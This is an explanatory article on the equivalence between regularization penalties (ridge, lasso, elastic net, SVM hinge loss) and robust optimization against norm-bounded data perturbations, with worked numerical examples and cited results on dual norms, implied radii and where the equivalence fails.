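# Which adversary a training regularizer implicitly defends against

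## How a penalty can stand in for an adversary

In machine learning, a regularizer is anything added to training that steers a model away from merely fitting the data, such as a penalty on large weights, random noise on the inputs, or softened labels. Practitioners use regularizers mostly because a model that fits its training data too closely tends to do badly on new data. Robust optimization instead assumes that an adversary may alter the data within stated limits, and chooses the model whose worst loss under those alterations is smallest. For many regularizers, the two procedures lead to the same model. The regularizer's implied adversary is the one whose worst-case problem has the same solution as the regularized problem. In *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014) explain that identifying this adversary is useful because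 it shows which changes in the data the penalty guards against. This protection does not extend to changes outside the adversary's limits.

### Scores, losses and perturbations

The simplest setting is a linear model. Its input x is a list of numbers called features, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or the count of each word in an email. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score, w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … . The score may be the prediction, as with a price, or its sign may decide between two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. A loss measures how far the score is from the known answer y; two common choices are the absolute error |y − w·x| and its square. Ordinary training chooses the weights that minimize the average loss over the training examples. Regularized training with a penalty minimizes this average plus λ times some measure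 of the weights' size, where λ is the strength of the penalty.

The adversary replaces x by x + δ. The perturbation set, or uncertainty set, contains every δ the adversary may use, and usually it contains all changes up to a certain size. Size needs a norm, which is a rule that assigns a length to a list of numbers. A norm gives zero only to the list of zeros, doubles when the list doubles, and never makes a sum longer than its parts together. Three norms recur in this subject:

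- the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries;
- the ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares;
- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the entries.

The radius ε is the largest allowed size of the perturbation δ. A full threat model also states what the attacker knows. The worst case assumes an attacker who knows the weights exactly, since only that attacker can be sure of finding the most damaging δ.

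### The dual norm

After the change the score is w·x + w·δ. The adversary's whole effect is the term w·δ, and x does not appear in it, so the damage to a linear score is the same at every input. The largest value of w·δ over all δ of size at most ε is ε times the largest value over all δ of size at most one. That second quantity depends only on w and on the norm that limits δ. It is itself a norm on the weights, and its name is the dual norm, written ‖w‖\*. Hence the identity behind most of the results on this topic:

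largest change in the score = ε‖w‖\*

Suppose a linear model has weights w = (3, −4), and an adversary tries to raise its score by adding a change δ, limited in size to ε, to the input. If the limit applies to each coordinate separately (ℓ∞), the adversary raises the first feature by ε and lowers the second by ε, so the score rises by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. If the limit applies to the length of δ (ℓ2), the best change points in the same direction as w, so δ = (0.6ε, −0.8ε) and the score rises by 1.8ε + 3.2ε = 5ε. If the limit applies to the sum of the absolute changes (ℓ1), the adversary changes only the second feature, because each unit of change there moves the score by 4 instead of 3, and the score rises by 4ε. The multipliers 7, 5 and 4 are the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of w.

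| Penalty on the weights | Limit on the implied adversary | The adversary's best move | Largest change for w = (3, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, sum of absolute weights | ℓ∞, each feature changes by at most ε | a small change to every feature | 7ε |
| ℓ2, length of the weights | ℓ2, the change has length at most ε | a change in proportion to the weights | 5ε |
| ℓ∞, largest absolute weight | ℓ1, the changes add up to at most ε | the whole change on one feature | 4ε |

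An ℓ1 penalty defends against an adversary with an ℓ∞ limit, who can change every feature slightly, while an ℓ∞ penalty defends against one with an ℓ1 limit, who can concentrate the change on one feature. People easily get this pairing backwards. The ℓ1 penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, and changing a feature with zero weight has no effect. The ℓ∞ penalty keeps any weight from standing out, so the adversary has no single heavy weight to exploit. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) applies these pairs to security. A spammer wants to change as few words as possible, so an ℓ1 limit fits the attack and an ℓ∞ penalty fits the defense. Someone altering an image may prefer to change many pixels slightly, because this leaves a faint blur instead of the visible specks that a few large changes would leave. The paper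 models that attack with an ℓ2 limit.

A claim that a model is robust "at radius 0.1" has to name the norm, because the same radius allows different changes to the input in ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1. The handwritten digits that Demontis and colleagues used have 784 pixels each. Changing every pixel by ε gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ size of ε, an ℓ2 size of 28ε and an ℓ1 size of 784ε. If every weight of a digit classifier were 0.01 or −0.01, an adversary with radius ε could move the score by 7.84ε in ℓ∞, 0.28ε in ℓ2 and 0.01ε in ℓ1.

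### Exact equivalence, bounds and averages

Writers on regularization often say that a penalty "is" a form of robustness. This can mean any of three claims of very different strength, and comparing squared error with absolute error is enough to distinguish them.

Suppose a model with weights w = (3, −4) receives the input x = (2, 1), for which the right answer is 1. The score is 2 and the absolute error is 1. An adversary who may change each feature by 0.1 can move the input to (2.1, 0.9), which raises the score to 2.7 and the absolute error to 1.7. In general, the worst absolute error at a point is |y − w·x| + ε‖w‖\*, because the adversary can always choose the sign of the change that makes the error larger. Averaged over the training set, the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss plus ε‖w‖\* for any weights. The penalty is therefore exactly equivalent to the adversary, and its strength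 λ is the radius ε. A proof of exact equivalence always shows both that no allowed perturbation raises the loss by more than the penalty and that some allowed perturbation raises it by exactly that much.

With squared error the adversary makes the same move but the algebra changes. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, give the worst squared error at a point as (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖\*)². Multiplied out, this is

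(y − w·x)² + 2ε|y − w·x|‖w‖\* + ε²‖w‖\*²

The formula is exact, but it is not the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the weights alone, because the middle term also contains the error. For a small radius, dropping the last term gives a good approximation. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, obtain the same first-order term for a form of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), in which the adversary picks a data distribution near the training distribution. The approximation gets worse as the radius grows. In the example above, it gives 1.14 against a true worst case of about 1.145 when ε = 0.01, 2.4 against 2.89 when ε = 0.1, and 15 against 64 when ε = 1. A small-radius result is therefore weak evidence about a large attack, and in this example it underestimates the worst-case loss.

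An upper bound is safer because if the loss plus the penalty is never smaller than the worst-case loss, a low penalized loss guarantees a low worst-case loss. The reverse does not follow, and the bound may be very loose. Bertsimas and Copenhaver consider regression in which the loss is the Euclidean norm of the errors and the adversary may change every entry of the data by up to λ. Adding an ℓ1 penalty of strength λ gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, but an upper bound requires multiplying that strength by the square root of the number of data points, which is a factor of 100 for 10,000 points. They also show that where equivalence fails, the robust and penalized problems may have no solution in common, whatever the penalty strength and the adversary's radius. Tuning the penalty then cannot recover the robust model, so a bound alone does not justify saying that the penalty trains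 against that adversary.

The claim with no adversary in it concerns random noise. Add to each feature an independent random amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and take the average squared error over the noise. The cross term vanishes because the noise has mean zero, and what remains is

(y − w·x)² + σ²‖w‖₂²

The added term is the penalty of ridge regression, the squared length of the weights. The penalized loss exactly equals the average squared error under noise, at any noise level. In the example with σ = 0.1, that average is 1.25, while an adversary with an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 raises the squared error to 2.25. The difference grows with the number of features, because random noise mostly points in directions that hardly affect the score. With 784 features, noise of standard deviation σ has a typical length of 28σ and typically moves the score by σ‖w‖₂. An adversary with a budget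 of the same length moves it 28 times as much. Hanselle and colleagues make a similar distinction. Noise on the inputs, label smoothing (softened labels) and Mixup (training on blends of two examples) each replace the training distribution with another single distribution, rather than a set of distributions from which an adversary could choose.

Part of the confusion arises because the same penalty can be derived from either an average or a worst case. The section *Robust approximation* in Boyd and Vandenberghe's textbook on convex optimization derives ridge regression from an average over random errors in the data and, for a suitable penalty strength, from a worst case over bounded errors. It also gives a small example in which the two approaches produce different solutions. The data vary by about 10 per cent with a single unknown parameter. The ordinary least-squares solution has the smallest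 error when the parameter is at its expected value, but its error climbs steeply towards the extremes. The worst-case solution has a larger error at the expected value, but that error barely rises over the whole range. The solution for the average falls between them. Whether the average and worst-case problems have the same solution therefore depends on the structure of the uncertainty, even though both can lead to ridge regression.

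Defining a perturbation set also requires specifying how the adversary's budget is divided among the training points. In *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026) study a family of regression problems that ranges from one budget shared by all points to a fixed budget for each point. With a shared budget, the adversary can make larger perturbations to the points where the model's errors are already largest. The dual norm of the weights appears in every problem in the family, but the rest of the objective changes.

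### Origins

The worst-case and noise readings of a penalty developed separately. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace robust optimization to a 1973 proposal by Soyster, which researchers took up again only in the late 1990s. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, minimized the worst error of a least-squares fit when the data are unknown but bounded, and interpreted the method as Tikhonov regularization, an older name for ridge-type penalties. Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues (1997), in *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties*, independently solved a similar problem by different means. For the noise reading, Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that a small amount of random input noise acts on a neural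 network like a penalty on how steeply its outputs change. He credited Webb with an earlier form of the result in 1993.

### New data and the size of the radius

The worst-case formulas above cover only perturbed copies of the training points, but a deployed model is used on new points. For a linear model, part of the guarantee carries over. The weights are the same everywhere, so an attack of size ε moves the score at a new point by at most ε‖w‖\* too. This limits the extra harm the attack can do, but not the error the model makes at that point without an attack. Ribeiro and colleagues note that adversarially trained models (models trained on inputs altered to raise the loss) often have much larger errors on attacked test points than on attacked training points. Limiting the error on new points requires a separate statistical argument. For example, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009), in *Robustness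 and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, first proved an exact equivalence for a standard family of classifiers and then separately proved consistency, meaning that the error approaches the best achievable as the data grow. For nonlinear models, even the limit on the attack's effect does not carry over, because the sensitivity of the score varies from one input to the next.

In practice, users commonly set a penalty's strength by trying several values and keeping the one that predicts best on held-out data. The implied radius is a by-product of this search, which doesn't take into account what an attacker can do. Changing a feature's units from metres to millimetres also changes what a radius of 0.1 permits. In ridge regression, the penalty's strength alone doesn't determine the radius. Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that the matching ridge strength equals the radius times the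 length of the list of errors, divided by the length of the weights. With weights of length 5 and a ridge strength of 2, the implied radius is 1 if the errors have length 10, and 0.1 if they have length 100.

Starting from the attacker does not always help either. In *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) describe the ε of ordinary adversarial training as an arbitrarily chosen constant, and point out that when ε is large enough, the best classifier ignores its input and always predicts the most frequent label. For regression, Ribeiro and colleagues use the training data to compute the threshold radius above which setting every weight to zero is optimal. This kind of training is therefore no use against an attacker whose real reach exceeds that threshold.

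## Weight penalties in linear regression

Ridge regression and the lasso are the two standard penalized methods for fitting a linear model. Both minimize the sum of squared errors plus λ times a penalty, which is the squared ℓ2 norm of the weights in ridge regression and the ℓ1 norm in the lasso. The adversary that leads to the formula |y − w·x| + ε‖w‖\* has a separate budget for each training example. The adversaries implied by ridge and the lasso instead have one budget for the whole dataset and can use most of it on a few examples.

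Let X be the table of training inputs, with one row for each of the m examples and one column for each feature. The adversary adds a table of changes Δ of the same shape. The model's errors are r = y − Xw before the change and r − Δw after it. The loss is ‖r‖₂, the square root of the sum of squared errors. Taking the square root doesn't change which weights fit best unless there is a penalty, in which case it affects how λ translates into a radius.

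### Proof of the equivalence

Bertsimas and Copenhaver cover both methods with one theorem. Choose any norm h on the weights and a radius ρ. The adversary may use any Δ that moves the predictions of every linear model by a limited amount: for all weights u, the length ‖Δu‖₂ must not exceed ρh(u). They prove that, for any weights w, the largest loss this adversary can cause is exactly

‖r‖₂ + ρh(w)

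No allowed change can do more damage than this. By the triangle inequality, the length of r − Δw is at most the length of r plus the length of Δw, and the limit on Δ means the length of Δw is at most ρh(w).

To do this much damage, the adversary has to push the errors in the direction they already have, because two lengths add up fully only when their directions agree. By the definition of the dual norm, there is a list v whose size in the dual norm of h is 1 and for which v·w = h(w). The adversary adds −ρ(rᵢ/‖r‖₂)v to the features of example i, so every row of Δ is a multiple of v and Δ has rank one. Each error grows from rᵢ to rᵢ(1 + ρh(w)/‖r‖₂), and the length of the errors becomes ‖r‖₂ + ρh(w). The change stays within the limit because it moves the predictions of a model with weights u by ρ|v·u|, which is at most ρh(u). If the model fits perfectly, r is zero and the adversary can push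 in any direction.

Suppose a model with weights w = (1.2, 1.6) makes errors of 3 and 4 on two training examples. The error vector has length 5 and the weight vector has length 2. With h as the ℓ2 norm and a radius of 1, the adversary lowers the two features of the first example by 0.36 and 0.48, and those of the second by 0.48 and 0.64. The errors grow to 4.2 and 5.6, so the error vector now has length 7, which is 5 + 1 × 2.

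The same proof works when the loss is the sum of the absolute errors or the largest absolute error, as long as the limit on Δ uses the same norm to measure changes in the predictions.

### The adversaries of ridge and the lasso

For ridge regression, h is the ℓ2 norm. The simplest matching limit is on the Frobenius norm of Δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the example, the squares of the four changes add up to 1. This adversary changes each training example in proportion to the model's error on it, so it doesn't change examples the model fits perfectly.

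Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, showed that the lasso defends against an adversary that can move each feature's column independently, by a bounded length measured over the whole dataset. If the limit on column j is cⱼ, the worst loss is ‖r‖₂ plus the sum of cⱼ|wⱼ|. Equal limits give the ordinary ℓ1 penalty. With a limit of 1 on each column in the example above, the adversary lowers both features by 0.6 in the first data point and by 0.8 in the second. Each column then moves by a length of 1, and the loss rises to 5 + 1.2 + 1.6 = 7.8. Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, has a section on the lasso's link with robust regression.

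Xu and colleagues also show how the two adversaries are related. If we list the length of the change to each column and limit the size of this list in some norm, the resulting penalty is the dual norm of the weights. This is the same pairing of norms that holds for a single input.

| Limit on the lengths of the column changes | Penalty | Worst loss in the example, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| the largest is at most ρ | ρ‖w‖₁ (lasso) | 7.8 |
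| the root of their sum of squares is at most ρ | ρ‖w‖₂ (ridge) | 7 |
| their sum is at most ρ | ρ‖w‖∞ | 6.6 |

Other limits on the adversary give less familiar penalties. If the adversary can corrupt at most k features, without the user knowing which, and move each by a distance of at most c, the penalty is c times the sum of the k largest absolute weights.

The lasso's adversary is a suitable model of the noise that instruments or preprocessing add to features. If a temperature sensor is typically wrong by 0.5 degrees, the vector of its errors over 10,000 readings has a length of about 50, so a limit of 50 on changes to that column would cover typical noise. A more reliable feature would get a smaller limit and a lighter penalty. Xu and colleagues show how to compute an upper bound on the probability that the noise exceeds a given limit when only its mean and variance are known.

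The column limits also explain why the lasso sets some weights to zero. A feature helps a model if its column lines up with the errors that the other features leave. If the part of the column that lines up with those errors is shorter than ρ, the adversary can cancel it completely, and the lasso gives the feature no weight. According to Xu and colleagues, a feature gets a nonzero weight if it stays relevant under all the allowed perturbations.

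This robustness does not keep the fitted weights from changing. Xu and colleagues prove that a method which favors sparse solutions cannot be algorithmically stable, which means that its output can change considerably when one training example changes. The equivalence limits the loss of a fixed set of weights on perturbed data, but not how far the weights would move if someone retrained the lasso on that data.

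Both adversaries change only the inputs. If they could also add a vector of length at most η to the answers, the worst-case loss would rise by η for any weights, so the best weights would stay the same. Handling a few grossly wrong answers requires a different loss. Bertsimas and Copenhaver note that minimizing absolute errors is generally more robust than least squares to errors in the answers, though not necessarily to errors in the inputs.

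### Many adversaries for one penalty

Other limits besides the Frobenius one also lead to ridge regression. Any matrix is a sum of mutually orthogonal rank-one matrices, whose sizes are its singular values. A spectral norm of a matrix is the ℓq norm of its singular values. With q = 2 this is the Frobenius norm, and with q = ∞ it is the largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a weight vector. Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that a limit of ρ on any spectral norm leads to the same penalty, ρ‖w‖₂. The adversary's best change has rank one and therefore a single nonzero singular value, so its size is the same under every spectral norm. No other change within the limit can do more damage, because none has a singular value above ρ.

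The sets can differ a lot in size. For a dataset with ten features and at least ten examples, a limit on the largest singular value allows changes whose Frobenius norm is up to √10, or about 3.2, times the radius. The ridge solution is also optimal against this larger set, because the extra changes have to spread over several directions and a single linear model is sensitive to only one of them.

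The adversary is not unique, but there is a largest one. If a perturbation set always gives a worst loss of ‖r‖₂ + ρh(w), then when the model fits perfectly, the loss after a change Δ is ‖Δw‖₂, which cannot exceed ρh(w). This bound is the membership condition of the set in the theorem, so that set contains every other set with the same penalty. For ridge regression, the largest set limits the largest singular value of Δ. For the lasso, it is the column-wise set. Bertsimas and Copenhaver obtain the same column-wise set by starting from the number of nonzero weights instead of the ℓ1 norm, as long as the weights are bounded.

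The theorem extends to problems in which the unknown is a matrix, such as matrix completion, which a service might use to predict how its users would rate films they have not seen. A common penalty there is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. The implied adversary distorts the fitted matrix by a linear map, whose effect on the observed entries may not exceed ρ times the matrix's nuclear norm. Bertsimas and Copenhaver also examine robust principal component analysis, which combines this penalty with a sum of absolute errors. Despite its name, it does not correspond to ordinary principal component analysis against any adversary of this kind, because such an adversary adds a penalty but does not replace the squared-error type of loss with absolute errors.

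### Where the equivalence fails

The elastic net combines the two penalties. Its unsquared form minimizes ‖r‖₂ + λ₁‖w‖₁ + λ₂‖w‖₂, and its adversary adds two tables of changes to the data. Each column of the first table has length at most λ₁, and the second table has Frobenius norm at most λ₂. Both tables can push the errors in the direction they already have, so the increases in loss add together. In the example with errors 3 and 4 and both limits at 1, the worst loss is 5 + 2.8 + 2 = 9.8.

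Bertsimas and Copenhaver describe the lasso part of this adversary differently, limiting the change to each entry of the table instead of each column. By their Theorem 4, that set gives no exact match, only the two bounds a factor of √m apart. When every entry may change by ρ, a column with m entries can move by a length of ρ√m, and the adversary can increase every error by the same amount, ρ‖w‖₁. This uniform increase points in the same direction as the existing error vector only if the errors all have the same size. Otherwise, the length of the error vector grows by less than the length of the change, and the damage depends on how the errors are distributed.

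With ρ = 1 and weights (1.2, 1.6), errors of 3 and 4 grow to 5.8 and 6.8, and their length rises from 5 to 8.94. An ℓ1 penalty would need a strength of 1.41 to match this increase. Errors of 5 and 0 also have length 5, but they grow to 7.8 and 2.8, with a length of 8.29. The matching strength is then 1.17, so no single strength fits both cases. A single strength does fit every case if the loss is the sum of the absolute errors or the largest of them. When the loss is the length of the errors, Bertsimas and Copenhaver prove that the upper bound is strict for almost every list of errors.

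The lasso and the adversarial objective can have different solutions for every choice of λ, as an example with three training points shows. Let the inputs be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), with answers 2, 2 and 4. Least squares gives the weights (2, 3). The lasso gives (2 − λ/2, 3 − λ/4) until the first weight reaches zero, so any positive λ lowers both weights. Against an adversary who may change each input entry by up to 0.1, the best weights are about (2, 2.83). This solution still fits the first example exactly and lowers only the second weight, which the lasso does not do for any λ.

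When the adversary's limit is on a norm of Δ, both problems return zero weights once the radius or the penalty is large enough, so the two families of solutions have at least that solution in common. Bertsimas and Copenhaver's stronger claim, that the families may not overlap at all, therefore does not hold in this case.

### The radius hidden in λ

Ordinary ridge regression minimizes ‖r‖₂² + λ‖w‖₂², whereas the theorem applies to ‖r‖₂ + ρ‖w‖₂. Xu and colleagues note that squared and unsquared versions of these problems coincide up to a change of coefficient. To find that change, compare the conditions for a minimum. Write Xᵀr for the list that contains, for each feature, the product of its column with the errors. Setting the slopes to zero gives

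squared problem: Xᵀr = λw

unsquared problem: Xᵀr / ‖r‖₂ = ρw / ‖w‖₂

The same weights satisfy both conditions when

ρ = λ‖w‖₂ / ‖r‖₂

This is Chandrasekaran and colleagues' formula for the ridge strength, solved for the radius. Since both problems are convex, weights that satisfy the conditions are minimizers. The formula applies when at least one weight and at least one error are nonzero. If the software averages the squared errors over the m examples instead of summing them, λ must be multiplied by m first.

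Two datasets each have four examples and one feature, which always equals 1. The target values are 3, 3, 3 and 1 in the first dataset and 7, 7, −5 and 1 in the second. Ridge regression with λ = 1 divides the sum of the target values by 5, so it gives a weight of 2 in both cases. The errors are 1, 1, 1 and −1 in the first dataset, a vector of length 2, and 5, 5, −7 and −1 in the second, a vector of length 10. The implied radius is therefore 1 in the first dataset and 0.2 in the second. The feature's column has length 2, so the adversary can change it by up to half its length in the first dataset but only a tenth in the second, even though the inputs, the penalty and the fitted model are identical.

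A heavier penalty raises the radius ρ only up to a limit. As λ grows, the weights approach Xᵀy/λ and the errors approach the answers y, so ρ approaches ‖Xᵀy‖₂/‖y‖₂. This limit is about 1.89 for the first dataset and 0.90 for the second. For any larger radius, the robust solution sets all weights to zero, but ridge regression never quite reaches zero. No λ makes ridge regression equivalent to defending the second dataset against an adversary with a radius of 1.

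The radius ρ also applies to the dataset as a whole. A radius of 1 spread evenly over 10,000 examples allows a change of 0.01 to each, though the adversary can use all of it on one example. Someone who assumes that every example can change by ρ at once will overestimate the protection by a factor of √m, where m is the number of examples.

For the lasso, the same comparison gives ρ = λ/(2‖r‖₂). The square-root lasso minimizes ‖r‖₂ + ρ‖w‖₁ directly, an objective that also arises from an adversary who shifts the data distribution. Standard guarantees for the lasso require λ to grow in proportion to the noise in the answers, which users rarely know. The length of the errors, ‖r‖₂, also grows with the noise, so the noise cancels from ρ. Users of the square-root lasso can therefore set ρ without knowing the noise. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a similar result for adversarial training with an ℓ∞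 limit, where a user can bound the prediction error by choosing the radius from the inputs, the number of features and the number of examples, without estimating the noise.

### A budget for every example

Adversarial training gives each example its own budget ε, which limits each row of Δ. The lasso corresponds to a limit on each column, and ridge regression to a limit on the whole table. If the errors are 3 and 4 and the weights have length 2, an adversary with a shared ℓ2 budget of 1 can raise the loss to 7. Splitting that budget equally gives each example 0.71 and almost the same worst loss, 6.99. If the errors are 5 and 0, the shared budget still gives 7, but the equal split gives 6.57, because half of the budget goes to an example on which the model makes no error. The shared budget and the equal split differ most when a few examples account for most of the error.

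The average of the worst squared error (|rᵢ| + ε‖w‖\*)² over the training set contains the cross term 2ε‖w‖\* × average of |rᵢ|. This term makes the objective different from those of the lasso and ridge regression, but the solutions can be very similar on real data. Ribeiro and colleagues compared the methods on records of 442 diabetes patients, predicting disease progression from age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure and six blood measurements. They plotted the ten weights as they varied the strength of each method. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ limit gave almost the same curves as the lasso, including the weights at exactly zero. With an ℓ2 limit, it resembled ridge regression, except that all the weights became exactly zero at a large enough radius.

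To explain the similarity, suppose all the answers are positive, each feature averages zero, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its answer. Every error is then positive, so the average absolute error equals the average error. The predictions average zero because the features do, so the average error equals the average answer, ȳ. The cross term becomes 2εȳ‖w‖\*, which is an ordinary penalty on the weights. With an ℓ∞ limit, the solution is also a lasso solution. Its strength is 2ε(ȳ + ε‖w‖₁) if the lasso averages its squared errors. If the average answer is 100 and the weights are small, a radius of 0.01 corresponds to a strength of about 2.

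This equivalence is much narrower than the one between the lasso and its column-wise adversary, since it holds only for some data and some weights. Subtracting the average from the answers, a common step before fitting, breaks the assumption that they are positive. For answers of either sign, Ribeiro and colleagues derive an approximate version, which assumes that the features are distributed symmetrically around zero. The diabetes curves therefore do not show that the lasso generally protects against a separate attack on every example.

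### The threshold for an exact fit

The resemblance ends when there are more features than examples. Many sets of weights then fit the training data exactly, and the minimum-norm interpolator is the one with the smallest ‖w‖\*. Ridge regression approaches the interpolator with the smallest ℓ2 norm as λ shrinks to zero, but does not reach it at any positive λ. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training returns the minimum-norm interpolator at every radius up to a threshold if the rows of X are linearly independent.

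A single example with an input of length 1 and an answer of 1 shows why. The best weights point along the input, so only their size a matters. For a between 0 and 1, the worst absolute error under an ℓ2 limit is (1 − a) + εa. Increasing a lowers this error if ε is below 1, so the solution fits the example exactly, and raises it if ε is above 1, so the solution is zero. Unlike absolute error, the squared loss of ridge regression has no corner at zero error, because the benefit of a slightly better fit shrinks as the error approaches zero.

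With several examples, there is usually a range between the exact fit and zero. The threshold is

1 / (m × largest absolute entry of α)

where α is the list of m numbers that maximizes α·y while Xᵀα has a size of at most 1 in the adversary's norm. Take two examples with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and answers 3 and 4, and an adversary with an ℓ2 limit. Here α is (0.6, 0.8), so the threshold is 1/(2 × 0.8) = 0.625. Up to that radius adversarial training returns the weights (3, 4), which fit both answers. From a radius of 5/7, or about 0.714, it returns zero. The whole transition takes place between these two values.

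Ridge regression on the same data returns (3, 4)/(1 + λ), which shrinks gradually as λ grows. Its hidden radius is 1 for every positive λ, because λ‖w‖₂ always equals ‖r‖₂. The robust problem with a shared budget returns the exact fit when the radius is below 1 and zero when it is above 1. At exactly 1 it has many solutions, including every ridge solution. On such data, even a correctly computed radius does not identify which model ridge regression will produce.

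Ribeiro and colleagues confirmed the threshold in experiments. On synthetic data with 60 training examples and 200 features, the training error of adversarially trained models dropped abruptly to almost zero at the predicted radius, while that of ridge regression and the lasso declined gradually. They repeated the test in four other settings, including predicting a wheat trait from genetic markers. In all of them, the ratio of the threshold to the typical size of an input increased with the number of features.

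Below the threshold, the training radius has no effect on the model. In the two-example case, training at 0.01 gives the same weights as training at 0.6, so readers can infer little about the model's robustness from its training radius. A high threshold does not guarantee robustness on new inputs either. Ribeiro and colleagues bound how much an attack on new data can increase the root mean squared error, using the ratio of the attack's radius to the threshold. For an interpolator, however, the threshold cancels out, leaving a bound of the attack's radius times ‖w‖\*, which holds for any linear model. In their experiments, training at the attack's radius did not always give the best results under attack.

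## Weight penalties and optimizers in linear classification

A linear classifier assigns the label +1 or −1 according to the sign of its score, w·x + b, where the constant b, called the intercept, is optional. Multiplying the score by the correct label y gives the signed score y(w·x + b), which is positive when the classifier is right. Support vector machines, a standard family of classifiers, measure errors by the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − signed score). This loss is zero for signed scores of 1 or more and rises by one unit for each unit the signed score falls below 1. In regression an adversary can always increase the error, but a hinge loss of zero may stay at zero under attack, so the match between penalty and adversary depends on the data.

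### One budget for the whole training set

In their 2009 paper on support vector machines, Xu and colleagues consider an adversary who moves each training input by some amount, where the sizes of all the changes may add up to at most ρ. They assume that no linear classifier separates the two classes in the training data. For any w and b, the largest total hinge loss this adversary can cause is then exactly

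total hinge loss + ρ‖w‖\*

Minimizing this expression is the usual penalized problem. The robust problem has no separate penalty, so the term ρ‖w‖\* comes entirely from the adversary.

A change of size a to a point lowers its signed score, and so raises its loss, by at most a‖w‖\*. With a total budget of ρ, the adversary can therefore raise the total loss by at most ρ‖w‖\*. It can reach this bound by using the whole budget on one misclassified point, which every classifier has because the classes are not separable. The signed score of that point is already below 1, so any further drop in the score raises the loss by the same amount.

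Suppose four training points have signed scores of −1, 0.5, 2 and 3, the weights have length 1, and the adversary has an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to divide among the points. The hinge losses are 2, 0.5, 0 and 0, a total of 2.5. The adversary can raise the total to 3 by attacking the first point, the second, or both, because every division of the budget among points with scores below 1 raises the loss equally. In ridge regression, by contrast, the best attack divides the budget in proportion to the errors.

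If each point had its own budget of 0.5, the total would rise to 3.5. The worst-case loss at a point would be max(0, 1 − signed score + ε‖w‖\*). Because the norm is inside the hinge, the extra loss depends on how many points have low scores, so no penalty on the weights alone can reproduce it. Xu and colleagues favor a shared budget because noise rarely pushes every point in its worst direction at once, and planning for that case makes classifiers overly cautious. This argument suits noise better than deliberate attacks, since a spammer who rewrites every message has a separate budget for each one.

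The shared budget is often tiny per training point. Software usually minimizes ½‖w‖₂² + C × total hinge loss, where C sets how much the errors count. Comparing the conditions for a minimum, as for ridge regression, gives a total budget of ρ = ‖w‖₂/C. If ‖w‖₂ = 2, C = 1 and there are 10,000 training points, the adversary can move each point by only 0.0002 on average.

### Many adversaries for one penalty

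An adversary who may change only one point, by up to ρ, causes the same worst-case loss as one who may divide ρ among all the points. The same is true of any adversary who can make any one of those single-point changes and whose changes never total more than ρ. For example, the sum of √(ρ × size of change) over all points could be capped at ρ. The adversary could then move a single point by ρ, but equal changes to two points could total only ρ/2. We therefore can't tell from the penalty whether the classifier is guarding against one badly corrupted record or many slightly corrupted ones.

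The changes to a single point need not form a ball either. Xu and colleagues give the example of photographs taken under varying light, where all the pixels get brighter or darker together. They allow a large overall change, of length up to c₁, but only a small departure from uniform brightening, of length up to c₂. With n pixels, the resulting penalty is roughly

c₁|w₁ + … + wₙ|/√n + c₂ × length of (w minus its average)

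The penalty applies mainly to the sum of the weights, because a uniform change in brightness does not affect the output of a linear classifier whose weights add up to zero.

The equivalence also lets the user set the penalty from knowledge of the noise. Xu and colleagues show that if the total size of the noise is random, the expected worst-case loss is again a penalized loss, with ρ equal to the expected total. Alternatively, the user can choose a ρ that the total exceeds only 5 per cent of the time. Then, with a probability of at least 95 per cent, the penalized loss is an upper bound on the loss under noise.

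### Why the classes must overlap

A linear classifier with weight 1 and no intercept gives the training point x = 2, with label +1, a signed score of 2. An adversary who can shift x by up to 0.5 can lower the score to 1.5. This is still above the hinge threshold of 1, so the worst-case hinge loss is zero, but the penalty adds 0.5 to the objective anyway.

The two problems also have different solutions. The penalized loss 0.5w + max(0, 1 − 2w) is smallest at w = 0.5, while the worst-case loss is zero for every w ≥ 2/3. On separable data, any classifier whose margin exceeds ρ has zero worst-case loss once its weights are large enough. These classifiers all minimize the worst-case loss, but their penalized losses depend on the size of their weights. The penalized loss is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because that half of the proof does not use overlap.

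The exact theorem does not apply to separable data. Such data are common, because a linear model with more features than training examples can usually fit every label.

### Perturbations in feature space

A kernel method applies a linear classifier to a long, possibly infinite, list of derived features Φ(x) instead of to x. It needs only a kernel function k(x, x′), which gives the product Φ(x)·Φ(x′) without computing either list. Xu and colleagues prove the same equivalence for kernel classifiers, where the adversary perturbs Φ(x). But with the popular Gaussian kernel, different inputs are always separable, so the penalized loss is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

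An adversary in feature space is stronger than one who changes the input, because most points in feature space do not correspond to any input. Let the kernel be exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), with feature map Φ. A classifier with weights Φ(x) and no intercept has a score of 1 at x. Moving the input by 1 moves its features by 0.89 and lowers the score to 0.61. An adversary who can move the features by 0.89 in any direction can lower the score to 0.11. Robustness in feature space therefore implies robustness to the corresponding input changes, but may be a much stricter requirement.

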